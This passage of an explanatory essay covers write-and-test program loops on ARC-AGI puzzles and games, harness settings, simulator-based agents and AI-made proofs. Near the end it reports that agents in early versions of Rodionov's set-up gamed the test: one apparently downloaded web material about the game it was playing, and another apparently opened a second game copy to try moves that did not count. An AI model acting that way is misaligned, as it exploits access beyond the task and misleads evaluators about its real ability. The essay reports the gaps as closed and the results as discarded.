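Suppose the network's first program moves the red cell to the end of the row. This works for the first example, but for the second it produces `. . G R` instead of `. R G .`. The comparison shows that the red cell should have stopped before the grey one. In the second round, the network writes a program that moves the red cell right until the next cell is occupied or the row ends. This program reproduces both examples and outputs `. G . . R` for the test.

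The second program could instead have been "Put the red cell just to the left of the grey one, or at the end if there is no grey", which also fits both examples but gives `R G . . .` on the test. Checking programs against the examples can rule out those that contradict them, but it can't determine which of two fitting programs is correct.

### From thousands of guesses to a coding agent

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried this method on ARC-AGI-1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model wrote about 5,000 programs for each puzzle. Greenblatt's code picked the dozen most promising, showed GPT-4o their outputs, and collected about 3,000 attempted corrections. It then chose the final answers by a vote among the programs that reproduced every example. The system solved about half of the public puzzles in the test. It needed far fewer candidates than there were in Wind's hand-written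 search, so GPT-4o's guesses were much better than chance.

The vote helps filter out programs that fit the examples by accident. If one wrong program in a thousand passes the examples, 8,000 programs will include about eight of these. They will often produce different outputs for the test grid, whereas all the correct programs will produce the same one.

GPT-4o learned nothing from one puzzle that it could use on the next. In 2025, Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer addressed this with SOAR, which trains a network on its own attempts, including the failures. The first program above is wrong for its puzzle, but it correctly solves another puzzle, in which `R . G .` becomes `. . G R`. SOAR relabels failed programs in this way and trains the network on them, much as DreamCoder trained on its "dreams". SOAR solved 52 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

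Programs had no obvious advantage over English instructions at that stage. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists Berman's system, which switched from Python to English instructions, at 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Eric Pang's system, which wrote programs and drew on DreamCoder's ideas, scored 77.1 and 26.0 per cent. Berman's system gave up the precision of an interpreter, because a network has to carry out English instructions itself, but it still scored slightly higher on both benchmarks.

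By December 2026, the network was handling more of the process. In the system Frieder describes, several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The underlying model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion weights. To fit it onto the contest's hardware, Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per weight. The system scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices, including further training on the agents' own runs, and not to the write-and-test loop alone.

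A second version scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-3, where the agents also have to collect their own examples.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones.

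A player must spend actions to learn the rules, so the score measures how many actions it needs compared with people. If a typical person finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the level's score is

(h ÷ a)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent, and one that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25 per cent. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose an AI matches people on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and never finishes the sixth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or about 54 per cent. A cap prevents it from making up for unfinished levels by using fewer actions than people do on the others. Only actions in the game count, so reasoning and running code don't lower the score.

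As with ARC-AGI-2, a score of 100 per cent is higher than a typical person's. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished every level. The value of h for each level comes only from people who completed that level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by two slightly newer models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which also scored below 1 per cent. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one key turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should angle the bucket correctly and then pour the paint to copy a target picture.

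Opus also won a level using the wrong rule that clicking teleported its character. The game was about pushing objects and matching shapes, but the first level happened to be winnable with the wrong rule, and Opus finished it in 37 actions. It applied the same rule in the second level, kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5's output often included the right idea, such as a mirror, but the model moved on to other ideas without acting on it.

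### How much the harness changes

Some of these failures had a simpler cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 frames at most. A model that sees a bucket turn but has lost its reasoning for pressing the key will have trouble connecting the turn with the paint.

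OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Later models show the same effect:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
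|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games, July 2026 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, reported in December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard harness, 81.2 per cent according to Faisal. Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79 per cent in November. The team Tufa Labs won the offline contest with 72.56 per cent.

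GPT-6 Astra improved in more than memory. It scored higher without its past reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did with its own, and it was playing harder games. But once Astra could keep its work, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent, more than it achieved in the standard harness at any setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. However, the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 per game, much more than the human testers, who received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

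ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models, and it argues that a truly general system should cope with a minimal interface. The Decoder quotes François Chollet saying that different settings are acceptable if companies report them clearly, along with the cost. The scores with reasoning retained seem fairer for comparing models with people, because the two settings contain no information about the games and the human testers could remember their thinking from a minute earlier.

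A harness designed around particular games may not help with others. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30 to 100 per cent. That gain is smaller than it looks if the 100 per cent comes from the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

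### Writing a game's rules as a program

Schema, a harness from the company Impossible Research and its university partners, applies the propose, run and revise loop to these games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues divide the work into two problems in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model must first decide what the coloured cells represent, such as a player, a wall or a door, and which of their properties matter. It must then find out how each action changes them and write this as a program. Schema tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and the model uses the program to plan.

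On the public games, Schema scored 98.98 per cent with two Claude models and 95.35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3 in the standard harness. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reran any game with a score below 80, using another model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

A similar agent shows the steps more clearly. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, has a language model write a simulator of the game in Python. The agent then works as follows:

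1. It replays all its past actions in the simulator and checks that every frame matches what really happened.
2. If a frame differs, it corrects the simulator.
3. It simplifies the code by replacing special cases with shared rules. Many simulators will fit a short history, and a simpler one is more likely to hold up later.
4. It looks for a winning series of actions inside the simulator, which costs nothing.
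5. It plays those actions in the real game and stops as soon as a frame differs from the prediction.

The last step makes every plan a test of the simulator. If the simulator predicts that a red block will stop at a grey wall but the real block passes through, the agent discovers the error after one action and can revise the rule before wasting more actions.

It would be natural to credit the simulator for the high scores. To test this, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of the agent on the 25 public games. The first had to keep only written notes on how the game worked. The others added a simulator, then prompts to simplify it, then programs for checking it against past frames:

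| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | With simulator | With simplification | With replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The version with a simulator but no checks scored lower than the version with notes in three of the table's four rows. The version with checks always scored highest, though sometimes only narrowly, and it used about two to three times as much computing as the version with notes. Using a better model raised scores more than using a better method. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the version with notes scored 96.0 per cent and the version with checks 98.8. Each agent played each game only once, so small differences could be luck. The games were public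 before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out, so they may have been in those models' training data.

All four versions could write and run Python at any time, so the results mean that a capable model can often manage with notes and a few throwaway scripts instead of a complete simulator, not that code is useless. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, provides further evidence. Its harness is based on research in which a model searched a log of its own history. That approach scored similarly to Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. The Strands agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

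### Astra's shorthand

In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra filled its notes with compact rules and a shorthand it made up for each game. In a game with extending arms, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan to change the arms of colours 8 and 10 in three ordered steps. In another game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction.

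These notes bind values to roles, as variables do. P, for example, stands for the player, and its value changes from turn to turn. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize considered Astra's unusually precise. Astra had to read its own shorthand and work out the consequences itself, because no interpreter ran the notes. They therefore resemble a person's algebra on paper more than a program.

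In a different harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game, a check that designers built into Schema and Rodionov's agent.

### Networks and proof checkers

In mathematics, a proof checker can take the place of the interpreter. Suppose a network has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and gives their sum as 2(a + b). The checker rejects this step because the two sides differ by 2. The network corrects the sum to 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number, and the checker accepts the proof.

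The same division of labour works on research problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so a fast way to do it is very unlikely to exist. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The network found that construction, and Lean can confirm that every step of the proof follows.

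A proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee than a set of examples. The accepted proof about odd numbers covers every odd number, while the two programs for the red cell passed every example but disagreed on the next grid.

### Did symbols win, or did learning?

The loop seems to support Marcus's view that networks need explicit operations on variables. Python provides these, and its interpreter doesn't make the occasional errors that ruin a network's long calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol needed code to solve Koplow and colleagues' longer problems reliably. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, the same model scored 38.3 per cent with its reasoning retained but no code, and 96.0 per cent when run as Rodionov's note-taking agent, which could use Python. The two set-ups also differed in their prompts and other details, so code may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains much of it.

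There is an equally good case for learning. Nobody specified the objects in a game for these models or gave them a language of grid operations. The models chose the concepts themselves, which Chalmers and colleagues had criticized earlier programs for leaving to people. Case and Danger's AlexNot, which relies on pattern-matchers that people wrote, scores much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than Frieder's system does. Tufa Labs won an earlier prize in the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a small model that plays by writing and running Python, and the team found that hand-made tools lowered the model's score, according to ARC Prize.

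Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that networks need outside symbolic machinery. ARC Prize gave Astra access to its own earlier reasoning but no interpreter, although a company could run tools behind the interface that testers use. Code seems to have helped Sol a great deal, but Astra, a stronger model, nearly reached the top score without it.

The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they answer different questions. The Python programs are symbolic in form, but a learned network supplied their content. The results support Sutton's objection to people writing knowledge in by hand. They also support Marcus's view that explicit rules and variables are useful, but offer less support for the idea that designers must build these into a system. Neither side is fully supported, because the models learned to program from code that people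 had written, and people also designed Python and Lean.

### Where the loop fails

Passing the check doesn't prove that a rule is correct, as Opus's lucky first level showed. Rodionov makes the same point about simulators, which may match every recorded frame and still be wrong about situations that haven't come up. In a game, an agent can use a few actions to look for a situation where two theories predict different results. In ARC-AGI-2, it has only the given examples, so it must rely on a preference for simpler rules or on a vote.

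An agent can also become stuck on one theory. In a run that Rodionov discarded after a computer failure, an agent with replay checks spent 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61. In another game, the same kind of agent scored 4.8 per cent with GPT-5.5 at its extra-high setting, but between 48 and 100 per cent at the other three settings. The check shows an agent that its simulator is wrong, but doesn't supply a better theory. Requiring an exact match can also waste effort, because the simulator must reproduce visual details that have nothing to do with the rules.

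A model may find a way around the task if the harness allows it. In early versions of Rodionov's set-up, one agent appears to have identified the public game it was playing and downloaded material about it from the web. Another seems to have opened a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that didn't count towards its score. Rodionov closed these loopholes and discarded the results. A high score from a harness with such gaps might be weak evidence that the agent had found the rules.

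The loop depends above all on exact feedback. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work in a subject only if they already have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly. Games and proofs meet the second condition unusually well. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. Testing a proposed rule for diagnosing patients may take months, and the outcome may have several possible causes. An analogy, such as the one between a loan and a bridge, may have no agreed answer against which an interpreter could check a program's output.
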